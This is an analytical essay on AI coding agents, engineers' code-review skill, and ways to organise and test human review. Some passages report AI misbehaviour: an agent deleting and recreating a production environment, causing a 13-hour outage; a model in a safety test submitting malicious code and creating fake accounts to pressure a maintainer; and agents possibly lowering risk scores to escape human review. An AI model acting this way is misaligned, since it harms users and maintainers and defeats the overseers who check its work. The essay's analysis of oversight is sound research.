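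If this is skill decay, it is nearly the reverse of what Casner and colleagues saw in airline pilots, who had more trouble with the thinking than with the controls. Reviewing code depends far more on the understanding that the engineer claims to have kept than on the ability to write Java from memory, but the test exposed only the loss of that ability. An engineer who can't write a tree finds out as soon as she tries, whereas a reviewer who has stopped noticing a certain kind of fault approves the change without knowing that anything was missed. Engineers' reports are therefore likely to overstate the importance of forgotten syntax and to miss a decline in finding defects. The engineer who took the test also gave up quickly, so nobody knows whether an afternoon's practice would have brought the skill back.

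The same essay describes engineers who "hardly even look at" the code. They have an agent write it, test whether it works, and ask the agent to fix it if it doesn't. A social-media post reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog describes similar behavior at an unnamed large company (Willison, 2026, *A quote from voxium*). According to the post, engineers at every level worked 12 to 13 hours a day under pressure to ship, and "Nobody is reading anything." The writer had been there for two weeks, and nobody appears to have verified the account. If it is accurate, engineers' ability to review code makes little difference at that company for now, because they aren't reading the code.

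Even strong engineers can miss poor code when they rely on agents. In *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*, Merz (2026) recalls that one of the best programmers on his team at Meta tried to merge code that used JavaScript to change an element's appearance when the mouse passed over it. Web pages have a much simpler built-in way to do this, and a programmer that good almost certainly knew it, so the mistake looks more like inattention than lost skill. Merz has some reason to be critical. He writes that he had to generate at least 90% of his code with AI to get a decent rating, and he suspects that Meta laid him off partly because he was slow to adopt it.

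### Engineers who feel more capable

Many engineers report that AI has widened what they can do. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon and interviewed 11 of them about GitHub Copilot. Three of the five researchers worked for the bank. Several interviewees felt more self-sufficient because they no longer had to interrupt a colleague or search the web for help. One, whose projects involved upgrading 30 to 40 libraries, had stopped visiting the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Another found projects that mixed Java and Python easier because Copilot left less documentation to read.

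This is a real gain, but doing more with a tool is different from knowing more. An engineer who uses AI to change code in a language she barely knows also has to check that code, and this is where she is least likely to spot a fault. She may learn the language as she goes, especially if she asks the AI to explain its choices, but the interviews don't show whether this happened. Developers at the bank did suggest considering technical expertise and ownership of their work when measuring AI's long-term effects.

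Of the nearly 3,000 developers who answered the bank's survey, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, but about 60% reported that it saved them less than an hour a week. Satisfaction and time saved were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.34), and nearly 400 people were very satisfied even though they reported saving no more than half an hour. A developer might like Copilot because it makes work less frustrating. Neither question covered skill, so the high satisfaction is not evidence that developers are keeping their skills.

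Using such surveys to track reviewer skill would require comparing engineers' answers with their performance on seeded defects, which none of these studies did. Engineers may misjudge how well they review and whether they are getting better or worse at it.

### Amazon's outages

In March 2026 Amazon called engineers in its online retail business to a meeting about a series of outages. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the Financial Times, which had seen the briefing note for the meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a large part of the system. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several characteristics of the incidents. One contributing factor it named was the use of generative AI in new ways for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards.

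Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, added in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Orosz suggests that less experienced engineers may have trusted the AI's output too much. The rule fits that explanation because it relies on senior engineers catching faults that juniors miss. But it would also help if the juniors were rushed, because it adds a second reading and slows releases. If outages fell after the rule took effect, Amazon could not tell from that alone which problem it had solved.

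A higher number of changes could explain part of the trend, since more changes bring more outages even if nobody has become a worse reviewer. Amazon was also judging some engineers partly by their use of AI and the number of changes they made, which gave them a reason to hurry. Separating these causes would require knowing how many changes people made with and without AI, how many of each kind failed, and who reviewed them, but the quoted parts of the note include none of this information.

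The sign-off rule also depends on a continuing supply of engineers who can still judge code well. It gives senior engineers more code to read, and junior engineers may learn little from the reviews unless the seniors explain what they reject.

An earlier failure at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, had a different cause. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use to calculate their costs. According to people who spoke to the Financial Times, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon publicly blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. Orosz likewise thinks an engineer gave the agent overly broad permissions.

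On either account, better code review might not have helped, because the agent seems to have acted directly on the system without submitting a change for review. The engineers needed to limit what the agent could do before it started. They may have failed to do this because they were in a hurry, or because they had not yet learned how agents behave. The second explanation would mean they lacked a skill that engineers can learn only by working with agents, rather than that their existing skills had decayed.

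Orosz also describes a bug on Anthropic's Claude website. When a paying customer started typing before the page had finished loading, the text box reset and the first words disappeared. Anthropic fixed the bug within three days of his public complaint. He links it to the company's heavy use of AI to write code, but he does not show that AI wrote the faulty part, and people made this kind of mistake long before coding agents existed. A reviewer might have missed it in the code, because spotting it required imagining someone typing while the page loaded. But anyone who started typing right after opening the page could have seen it, so the failure probably reflects inadequate testing more than a lack of skill.

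### A codebase that nobody could explain

In November 2026 the French technology site Developpez.com reported on an unnamed company that had used AI to write all its code for a year. According to the article, *Un an après avoir décidé de générer 100 % de son code*, management had imposed the policy, and productivity at first reached a record. The code then grew out of control. No humans had reviewed it, and by the end of the year nobody could explain how most of it worked.

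This is an extreme case of comprehension debt, and the most obvious cause is missing review. The company's engineers had apparently never read this code, so their failure to understand it does not show that they had lost the ability to read code. A year without practice might also have weakened that ability, but the agents could not make sense of the code either, which suggests that it had become unusually hard to follow. The company could test this by asking experienced outside engineers to explain the same parts of the system. If they also failed, retraining the staff would do little good until someone had simplified the code.

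A company whose code comes entirely from AI will not necessarily end up like this. Nolan (2026) reports that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, had written no code by hand for more than two months, and that he put the AI-generated share of code across the company at "pretty much 100%". OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes building a new product with a team of agents, starting from an empty repository in August 2025. OpenAI treated its engineers' time and attention as the scarce resource and tried to make the most of both.

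These firms sell coding agents, so they have a commercial reason to describe the experience favourably. They also have unusually skilled staff and early access to the best models. OpenAI's account covers only the first five months, and the company that Developpez.com describes may still have had record productivity at that stage. Still, the comparison suggests that knowing the share of AI-written code does very little to help an outsider judge whether anyone understands it.

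StrongDM, a security-software company, went further and banned human review. Willison quotes its principles, which include "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Its engineers write specifications and scenarios, which describe how the software should behave in particular situations. Agents repeatedly revise the code and test it against them. Willison finds the ban on review the most interesting principle, and asks how it could be sensible when AI is so prone to mistakes that no person would make.

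The main difference from the opaque codebase may be that StrongDM deliberately replaced reading the code with another check. The work still requires skill, now in thinking of the right scenarios, and for the online shop that again means knowing about the several servers.

Scenarios for normal use are also a poor defence against code that a person or an AI has written to do harm. In a July 2026 test that the UK's AI Security Institute described in October, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Reviewers therefore have to look for deliberately hidden harm as well as honest mistakes.

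## Ways to keep engineers' own skills in use

After its outages, Amazon required more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes. That rule uses the skill senior engineers already have, but does little to maintain it or pass it on. Firms could try to do both, for example by having engineers regularly work without AI or by using agents that quiz their users. Most of the evidence on whether these methods work comes from aircraft pilots, schoolchildren and volunteers practising fractions.

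### Regular work without AI

An engineer who sometimes fixes a bug without an agent has to reproduce the bug, form a theory about its cause and test it. Aviation regulators similarly recommend that pilots sometimes fly manually, because they can lose skills when automation does most of the flying.

In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration advises airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary flights as well as in the simulator. It says crews should sometimes fly a whole departure or arrival by hand, and potentially the entire flight. They can also switch off only some of the automation. The captain decides when, considering the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. The advice is not binding, but US rules do require airlines to train pilots in certain manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall.

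A software firm could copy much of this. An engineer might choose a bug that is neither urgent nor dangerous and fix it by hand, or find the cause herself and then let an agent write the fix. The bugs would have to vary, because an engineer who only fixes small display bugs by hand gets little practice at tracing a double charge across several servers. The FAA similarly warns that pilots know some training exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their underlying skill, and it recommends unexpected scenarios.

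The main drawback of working without AI is lost output. At the company with the productivity mandate, He and colleagues estimated that developers' output was 46% higher at their April 2026 level of AI use. With a gain of that size, an engineer who spends a tenth of her time working without AI loses about 3% of her output. If agents made her five times as productive, she would lose 8%.

Nobody seems to know how much practice is enough. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, "unless based on validated scientific evidence". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about manual flying on passenger flights. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it encourages manual flying where feasible, but asks airlines to assess conditions carefully and to use flight data to check whether flights become less precise. Some European airlines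 require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever they can.

It is also unclear whether the regulators' advice has preserved pilots' skills. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general criticised the FAA's oversight in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). According to AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills*, the report found that the FAA had not evaluated whether pilots were flying manually any more than before. PBS's *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp* reports that the FAA agreed to develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines in which 30% admitted knowing little about how well their pilots fly by hand, so those airlines could hardly tell whether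 a policy on manual flying was working.

Simulator studies connect pilots' practice with their skill. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 57 pilots with very different amounts of practice and training, and found that these differences significantly affected how well they flew by hand. But the pilots' jobs determined how much they practised, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A better test would have some airlines or crews adopt a manual-flying policy before others and measure everyone's skill before and after.

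The airline survey also suggests why a policy of practising without agents might fail. Pilots avoided manual flying because small deviations would show up in the flight data their employers monitor, and the least experienced pilots practised least. Engineers under an AI mandate have a similar reason to avoid practice, because a day without agents lowers their recorded AI use. A firm would have to exclude practice time from its usage figures, and probably schedule it for juniors rather than make it optional.

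### Working out an answer before seeing the agent's

A smaller change is for engineers to keep using agents but think through the problem before reading the agent's output. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people who produce an answer themselves perform better later than people who only read one.

Before opening an agent's change, a reviewer could write down what she expects it to alter and one way it might fail. For the online shop, she might write that a second click could reach a different server. She may be less likely to think of this after reading the tidy code and its passing tests. Spending five minutes on each of the 44 pull requests that the average developer submits per month at the company with the mandate would take less than four hours.

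She could also ask the agent to explain its approach. This may teach her something, but an agent that has overlooked the extra servers will probably leave them out of its explanation too. Her own prediction gives her something independent to compare with the code.

Programmers who asked for explanations in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did better on the quiz than those who delegated everything, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research, notes that these groups were too small to be strong evidence. Maier and colleagues cite another study in which access to AI made no difference to learning on average. In that study, people who asked the AI for solutions tended to understand less, and those who asked for explanations tended to understand more, though this could reflect differences between the people themselves.

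Software can require engineers to use their own skills. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) mentions programming tools that make learners engage with a problem before they see the AI's code, or explain the code before they can accept it. An engineer would face such a requirement many times a day, and might soon type whatever lets her continue.

### Tutors that give hints

The strongest experiment on changing the AI itself took place at a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports on nearly 1,000 students in mathematics classes. One group practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, another with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes. The experiment covered about 50 classrooms and four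 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

| Compared with students who had no AI | Grades while practising | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat interface | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The hints therefore removed most or all of the harm, but the students still learned no more than those with textbooks. Anyone who saw only the practice grades would have thought the tutor group had learned far more. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

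Because the tutor both gave hints and used material from teachers, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The students were also learning something new, so the result is much more relevant to how junior engineers build skills than to how senior engineers lose them.

AI companies already offer modes that guide learners, including ChatGPT's Study Mode and Claude's Learning Mode. A firm could use something similar to train new engineers, but it would be much harder to use for everyday work, since firms buy coding agents to produce code. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them depend on the system more, and that users find ways around the restrictions. An engineer with a deadline could avoid them by opening an ordinary agent.

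### Feedback on how much people delegate

Maier and colleagues tried to change people's behaviour without restricting the AI. In August 2026, they had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without help. Most had an assistant that offered guidance by default but gave complete answers on request.

After each problem, some participants received short feedback on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, along with a reminder to monitor their own understanding. Others earned points based on how much of the work they did themselves. A correct answer earned ten points if they had used no AI or only guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the whole answer. A fourth group with the assistant got both the feedback and the points.

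| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the whole answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI alone | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, plausible range 0.22 to 1.00). It raised the odds of a correct answer on the later test by about half (odds ratio 1.51, plausible range 0.98 to 2.33). Average scores were about five percentage points higher with feedback, or a third of a question on a six-question test. The researchers had planned to test only for improvement. Under the more usual test for an effect in either direction, both results would narrowly miss statistical significance.

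People who received feedback were about as likely as the others to ask for at least one complete answer, but the feedback seems to have made them less likely to keep doing so. After asking for one, they asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback.

The points had no clear effect on either outcome. But they made people consult the assistant less overall, which suggests that a firm that caps token use to protect skill could deter useful questions as well as delegation. The points were worth no money, so a financial incentive might work differently.

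AI alone did not significantly lower test scores in this experiment. Maier and colleagues suspect this was because people had to ask explicitly for a complete answer, and fewer than 40% of those with AI alone ever did. A coding agent normally produces the complete answer as soon as someone describes the task, so engineers' skills may suffer more. Feedback might then help engineers more, or it might be too weak to help.

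A coding tool could tell an engineer that agents had traced the last five timing faults assigned to her, and suggest that she trace the next one herself. This would take little extra work, since many firms already log how their staff use AI. It would probably work better if the message went only to her, because if her manager saw it too, she might try to improve the count instead of her skill. Maier and colleagues tested people immediately after a short session, so their results don't show whether any benefit lasts.

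### Agents that teach

Mehra and colleagues, researchers at the consulting firm Accenture, want developers to learn from the agent's work as it happens. Their prototype, SHIELD, runs beside a coding agent and records what the agent changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD then looks for an idea the developer may not know and queues a question about it. If her answer reveals a gap, she gets a short lesson and, later, another question to check whether she has learned the idea.

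In an example of how SHIELD works, an agent changes how a payment system resends failed messages. The old code retried at fixed intervals, while the new code waits longer after each failure, with some random variation. SHIELD prompts the developer to explain the key idea behind the change. Her answer shows that she only partly understands it, so SHIELD offers a lesson.

SHIELD is meant to avoid interrupting developers. It skips ideas that are trivial or that the developer already seems to know, and it queues its questions so she can decide when to answer. Under a mandate that raises output targets, she may never get round to them. SHIELD also bases its initial estimate of what a developer knows on code she wrote without AI, and anyone who started her career with agents will have little of that.

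A more basic limit is that the lessons come from the coding agent's account of its own work. An agent explaining the shop's list of payments could teach a junior engineer why the shop must remember earlier payments without mentioning that each server keeps a separate list. Mehra and colleagues report promising reactions to demonstrations inside Accenture, but they have not yet studied whether developers learn from the lessons.

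### Mentoring and working in pairs

A mentor can notice what a junior engineer has not thought to ask. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how AI has changed mentoring in Google Summer of Code, which has paired newcomers with mentors on public software projects since 2005. They analysed 194 replies on the mentors' mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators in June and July 2026. Three of the researchers work for Google.

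Mentors used to judge newcomers partly by their code, but AI has made this less reliable. One mentor accepted an applicant with a convincing proposal and later found that the applicant didn't know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another mentor's mentee said, "I won't be able to create more PRs until my AI limit renews."

Mentors responded by checking more, and some asked applicants to write code on a video call with their screens shared. One estimated that reviewing a change took 20% to 30% longer when a contributor disclosed using AI. Others said that checking and enforcing rules left them less time to guide people, and one organisation withdrew from the programme because it could not handle the extra work. AI also saved some time, for example by summarising pull requests and doing a first review.

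The projects' rules affected how useful the checking was. Mentors found bans on AI-written code nearly impossible to enforce because they could seldom prove who or what had written a contribution. A rule that newcomers must understand their code was easier to apply because a mentor could ask a contributor why she had chosen an approach and how she had tested it. The conversation would also teach the contributor something. Asking does not always work, though, and one mentor who asked contributors why they had made a change received an AI-generated answer.

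Engineers may learn even more by working through a fault together. One mentor described debugging with a contributor as serious mental effort that had helped both of them grow. A firm could pair a junior engineer with a senior one to diagnose a fault, with the junior proposing each step before either consults an agent. This takes two people's time, and the senior's is already in demand for reviews.

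Xing and colleagues' study shows why mentoring has become harder and gives plausible reasons to prefer questions about understanding over bans. However, the researchers did not interview any mentees or measure what mentees learned. No one has yet tested whether those questions produce better reviewers.

### Debugging and on-call duty

On-call engineers take turns responding when a live system fails. They start with the symptoms and have to work back to the cause, which helps them recognise similar faults when reviewing proposed changes. They also soon find out whether they were right, which reviewers often don't.

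Agents can also take over diagnosing outages and other production failures. A firm that wants its engineers to keep learning from this work could ask the on-call engineer to write down a theory of the cause before reading the agent's. During a serious outage, the agent should start at once because customers are waiting. The engineer could still work out the cause from the logs afterwards, without looking at the agent's diagnosis.

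Old incidents also make good debugging practice. A team could restore the faulty version of the shop's payment code on a test system and ask someone who had not worked on it to find the double charge. A session might take an afternoon, plus preparation time. It would suit senior engineers who rarely debug any more, and juniors could watch how they narrow down the cause.

The case for this kind of practice rests mainly on reasoning. Shen and Tamkin's debugging results give it some support, but the Boeing 747 pilots who said they had practised diagnosing faults in training did no better than the others. A firm would therefore probably need many different incidents for its engineers to practise on.

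### Whether the skill is worth paying for

All these practices use paid time to preserve skills that could lose their value. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 people answered both times. They propose a new category, "supervisory engineering work", for directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces. If this is becoming the main job, engineers might do better to practise it than to write code by hand. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites a survey of South Korean industry experts who thought employers now valued creative problem-solving, skill with AI and knowledge of the business area more than technical coding skills.

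It is also uncertain whether using AI erodes the skills that practice is meant to protect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the evidence on deskilling in software engineering as "documented concern, causal evidence pending". Maier and colleagues cite their own meta-analysis of coding studies, which found that generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on learning.

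One reply is that evaluating and correcting code are exactly the skills at risk. That is a reason for engineers to practise diagnosis and prediction, but a much weaker reason to practise syntax or routine coding.

The earlier example of the two invented teams gives a rough idea of when practice would be worthwhile. Suppose the careful team has ten engineers who each spend a tenth of their time without AI and lose 3% of their output as a result, or about six working days a month across the team. If the practice prevents the fall in reviewer skill from 0.60 to 0.45, it stops about two serious defects a month, so it is worthwhile if each would have taken more than three days' work to deal with. A double charge that reached customers could easily take that long.

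For the hurried team, practice would prevent only about one defect a month, so to break even, each defect prevented would have to save six days of work. An AI reviewer would catch some of these defects anyway, and with more productive agents, engineers would give up more output while practicing. The least certain assumption in the calculation is that practice works.

A firm can stop having engineers practice writing code by hand whenever agents become good enough to make it unnecessary, but if it stops too early, it may need years to train engineers who can judge code well. This is another reason to keep some practice going, and it is strongest for juniors, who have no earlier skill to fall back on. It would not justify having every engineer write a large share of her code by hand.

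### How strong the evidence is for each practice

The table ranks the practices by how well the best study of each can show an effect on people's own skill.

| Practice | Best evidence | People studied |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor that gives hints | Large field experiment; removed most of the harm to learning | High-school students |
| Feedback on delegation | Randomised experiment; small, borderline gain right after practice | Adults doing fractions |
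| Regular work without automation | Simulator comparisons; more practice went with better flying | Airline pilots |
| Asking for explanations | Patterns among people who chose how to use AI | Programmers, many of them experienced |
| Mentoring and paired debugging | Interviews about mentors' experiences | Mentors on public software projects |
| Debugging drills and on-call duty | Reasoning, with mixed hints from other studies | Programmers and airline pilots |
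| Agents that teach | A working prototype | Nobody yet |

None of these studies assigned professional engineers to one of the practices and later tested how well they reviewed code without help. Shen and Tamkin's experiment comes closest because it included experienced programmers, but the participants chose whether to ask for explanations.

The practices most like code review have some of the weakest evidence. Hints helped teenagers who were learning mathematics, but that is little evidence that senior engineers will still notice a fault that depends on two servers. Tracing an old incident is much closer to that task, but none of these studies measured its effect. The case for starting with that, or with writing down a prediction before reading a change, rests more on how easy they are to try than on the evidence so far.

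## Ways to organise human review and test whether it works

Keeping engineers' skills in use does little good if they have no time to read the changes. Firms can also change the review process, for example by limiting how many changes wait for review or by choosing which ones people must read in full. They can then plant known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them.

### Planning review time along with output

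A firm that sets an output target also needs to estimate how long reviewing that output will take. At the company with the productivity mandate, the average active developer opened about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' sample described a reviewer spending 45 minutes on a change. If engineers shared the reviews equally and spent that long on each, their monthly review time would grow from about 16 hours each to 33, a fifth of their working time. If the firm still allowed only 16 hours, they could spend 45 minutes on only about half of the changes.

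*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a year the average change submitted by a person doubled in length and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, which works out to about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

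A firm can cap the number of changes an engineer has open. If the limit is three, her agents have to stop submitting work once three changes are waiting for review, which gives her a reason to help clear the queue. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 171 people suggested a team rule. Of these, 30 wanted controls on volume, such as a limit on one contributor's open AI-written pull requests, and another 24 wanted to keep generated changes narrow or split them into stages. About half of all respondents said they already put off reviewing very large AI-written changes that had not been split up. The survey did not test whether caps or smaller changes help reviewers find more defects.

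Small changes are easier to read but can still be dangerous. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, found that including the number of lines added or deleted made its model worse at predicting risk. Splitting a change can also hide how its parts interact, so someone should still review the whole change.

Review coverage is easy to measure, but engineers can meet a coverage target by approving changes unread. Review depth is harder to measure. A comment quota would encourage trivial comments, and engineers could meet a minimum reading time by leaving a change open without reading it. It might be better to have a second engineer review a random sample of approved changes without seeing the first review. Agarwal and colleagues' model predicts that rules requiring careful review will make reviewers more effective but slower, but nobody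 has tested this prediction.

### Letting people read the riskiest changes

If a team cannot read everything carefully, it has to decide what to read first. Suppose ten engineers submit 440 changes a month and together have 160 hours to review them. Spending 45 minutes on each change would take 330 hours. The table uses invented numbers to show one way to stay within the 160 hours.

| Kind of change | Changes a month | Human review | Hours |
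|---|---|---|---|
| Touches security, money or customer data | 88 | Full reading, one hour each | 88 |
| Other changes to how the product behaves | 220 | Brief reading, 15 minutes each | 55 |
| Routine changes, such as documentation | 132 | Random tenth, 30 minutes each | about 7 |

With this plan, the team accepts that it will miss more defects in the middle group. The plan also fails if twice as many changes as expected involve money or customer data. The team would then have to revisit its output target as well as its review rules.

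Agarwal and colleagues expect that sorting changes by risk would shorten delays and that requiring human approval of every change would lengthen them. Yang and colleagues also advise firms to put more human and automated effort into complex changes, where AI reviewers are less reliable.

Meta has used risk-sorted review in production. Its system, called RADAR, clears some changes without any human reading. An agent-written change has to pass several checks:

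1. It must come from an approved source and stay out of excluded areas, such as open-source code. If an agent made it by following a standard set of instructions, those instructions must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and led to few reverts or rejections.
2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Instructions with a good record qualify if the change is among the safest 50%, while most other AI-written changes must be among the safest 20%.
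3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It approves only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its confidence at eight or more out of ten.

The change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. Meta also caps the number of changes each set of instructions can produce per day, with caps ranging from 10 to 2,000. Changes written by people can also qualify, but by default only if they are among the safest 5%.

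RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them by the time of the study. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and had production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. This is evidence that Meta can automate many reviews without an obvious rise in failures. But Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and the system selects safe ones, which would have failed less often under human review too. Adams and colleagues also do not give separate incident rates for before and after Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. They report that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", but a reduction cannot exceed 100%, so the time saved is unclear.

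The study did not measure whether engineers found more defects in the changes they still reviewed. Junior engineers could also lose chances to learn the codebase if they have fewer easy changes to review. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of shared knowledge acceptable so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn that this may change as automation expands.

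### When the sorting is automated

A model that sorts changes by risk can miss dangerous ones. Prime Video freezes all releases during some live events, and the study proposes using its model to let safe changes through. In a test on data from 2024, the model caught 78.8% of risky changes, so about one in five would have gone through as safe. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 in every 1,000 changes caused incidents, reviewers would read 100 flagged changes, including six of those 10, and the other four would be among the 900 unflagged changes. Reading the flagged changes is a much better use of time than reading 100 chosen at random, but it would be a mistake to treat the other 900 as safe.

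The score also depends on which failures the firm recorded. Meta's model mainly predicts production incidents. If a shop charged a few customers twice and refunded them without logging an incident, the model's training data would not include the error. The data would also contain little about code that works but that the team no longer understands.

Engineers may learn to lower a change's risk score without lowering the risk. Meta first used its score to block risky changes during code freezes, periods when it restricts releases. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), developers could see the score, the reasons for it and ways to reduce it. This helps engineers who want to make a change safer, but it also shows an engineer in a hurry, or her agent, what to alter to avoid human review.

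An AI reviewer may find a fault and still approve the change. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the smallest model accepted 28 wrong changes at high effort, and 16 of those reviews had named the defect. The model may have classed the behaviour as not required by the bug report. A system that acted only on the verdict would release the change without an engineer seeing the warning. Firms could avoid this by sending a change to a person whenever the AI reviewer names a possible functional fault.

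*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. It recommends combining several checks for high-risk changes, including tests written by people, review by the code's owners and a trial release to a small share of users. But it points out that requiring a person to read every line would limit agents' output to what people can review.

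Fixed rules can cover some of the gaps. The online shop could require a person to read every change to its payment code in full, whatever score the model gives it. This rule would still miss some dangers. If the shop had originally run on one server, keeping a list of payments in memory would have worked. The fault would have appeared when someone added a second server, perhaps by editing one line of a settings file outside the payment code, where the rule would not apply.

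Random checks can show how often the system clears changes that contain serious defects. If careful reviewers read 300 randomly chosen cleared changes and found no serious defects, the team could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of cleared changes contain serious defects that these reviewers could find (the upper end of the 95% interval is about 3/300). The team could be less sure about defects the reviewers were unable to find.

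### Explaining a change before merging it

A team can require the engineer who submits a change to explain it in her own words. For the shop's fix, a reviewer might ask where the list of payments is kept and what happens when two clicks reach different servers. If the engineer doesn't know, she has to find out before the team merges the change. This could reduce comprehension debt because at least two people would have thought about how the code works.

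In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 55.6% of respondents would ask newcomers they suspected of submitting AI-written code and moving on to show that they understood a change before the respondents reviewed it. 51% put off AI-written changes that altered behaviour without adding tests. A third of the people who suggested team rules wanted evidence suited to the kind of change, which for a database change could include a plan for undoing it.

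However, an agent can write a convincing explanation as easily as it writes code. Vague AI-generated descriptions were the most common reason respondents put off a review, but newer agents may write specific descriptions that are just as wrong. A short conversation is harder to fake, and the reviewer can ask about cases the description leaves out. Ten-minute conversations about all 44 of an engineer's monthly changes would take more than seven hours of her time and as much of her colleagues', so a team would probably keep them for risky changes.

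The survey recorded what reviewers wanted but did not test whether explanations prevent defects. Explanations also depend on the reviewer asking a good question, and someone who has forgotten that there are several servers might accept a fluent answer that never mentions them. Amazon's sign-off rule has the same weakness.

### Rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals

Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more agent changes as they gained experience. They proposed, but did not test, three ways to counter habituation. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent changes, have someone recheck changes from long runs of approvals, and show reviewers their approval rates over time alongside later defects.

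Rotation would probably have to give reviewers a break from all agents' changes. Among reviewers who had dealt with more than one agent, Yu and colleagues found that approval rates rose by roughly nine to ten percentage points for Codex, Copilot and Devin. If habituation caused this rise, moving a reviewer from one agent's work to another's would do little. However, the comparison covered only 75 combinations of reviewer and agent, and approval rates fell for a fourth agent, Cursor, which accounted for ten of them.

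Rotation also has a drawback, because reviewers who know the files tend to give deeper feedback. A team could keep one reviewer who knows the payment code and rotate a second, who would learn the system and might question something the first takes for granted. This doubles the reading, so the team would have time for it only on important changes.

A long run of approvals does not show that a reviewer has stopped reading. If 95% of the changes she sees deserve approval, she will approve any given 20 in a row about 36% of the time, even if she reads every line. When an audit finds such a run, a second reviewer should therefore check some of the changes, without presuming that the first was at fault. If the second reviewer finds serious defects that the first missed, the team still needs to find out whether the first had enough time and knew enough about the code.

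Showing reviewers their approval rates also carries a risk. A reviewer who knows that her manager is watching for runs of approvals may reject a good change or request a pointless correction to break one. Showing later defects alongside the rates, as Yu and colleagues suggest, would help show whether her approvals were justified, but few reviewers will have enough known defects for a reliable comparison.

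### Planting errors to measure skill

Seeded defects avoid this problem because the tester knows which defects were planted. The programmer Gerald Weinberg described the method in 1970 as a way to train, motivate and evaluate programmers. He borrowed it from a US air-defence system that used false signals to keep radar operators alert. Software testers later used it to estimate how many bugs remained in a program.

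Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an example in which testers plant 100 faults and find 73 of them, along with 219 real ones. If the real faults were as easy to find as the planted ones, the 219 would be 73% of 300 real faults, leaving 81 still to be found. If the planted faults were easier to find, more than 81 would remain.

Airports have used a similar method for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation regulator introducing scanners that occasionally added an image of a gun or another threat to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and recorded whether the security officer noticed. Many countries now require such systems, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

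Besides measuring performance, the method uses false threats to give officers something to find and immediate feedback. People are more likely to overlook something they rarely encounter, and most officers almost never see a real bomb. Code reviewers may need the same help as agents improve and serious defects become rarer.

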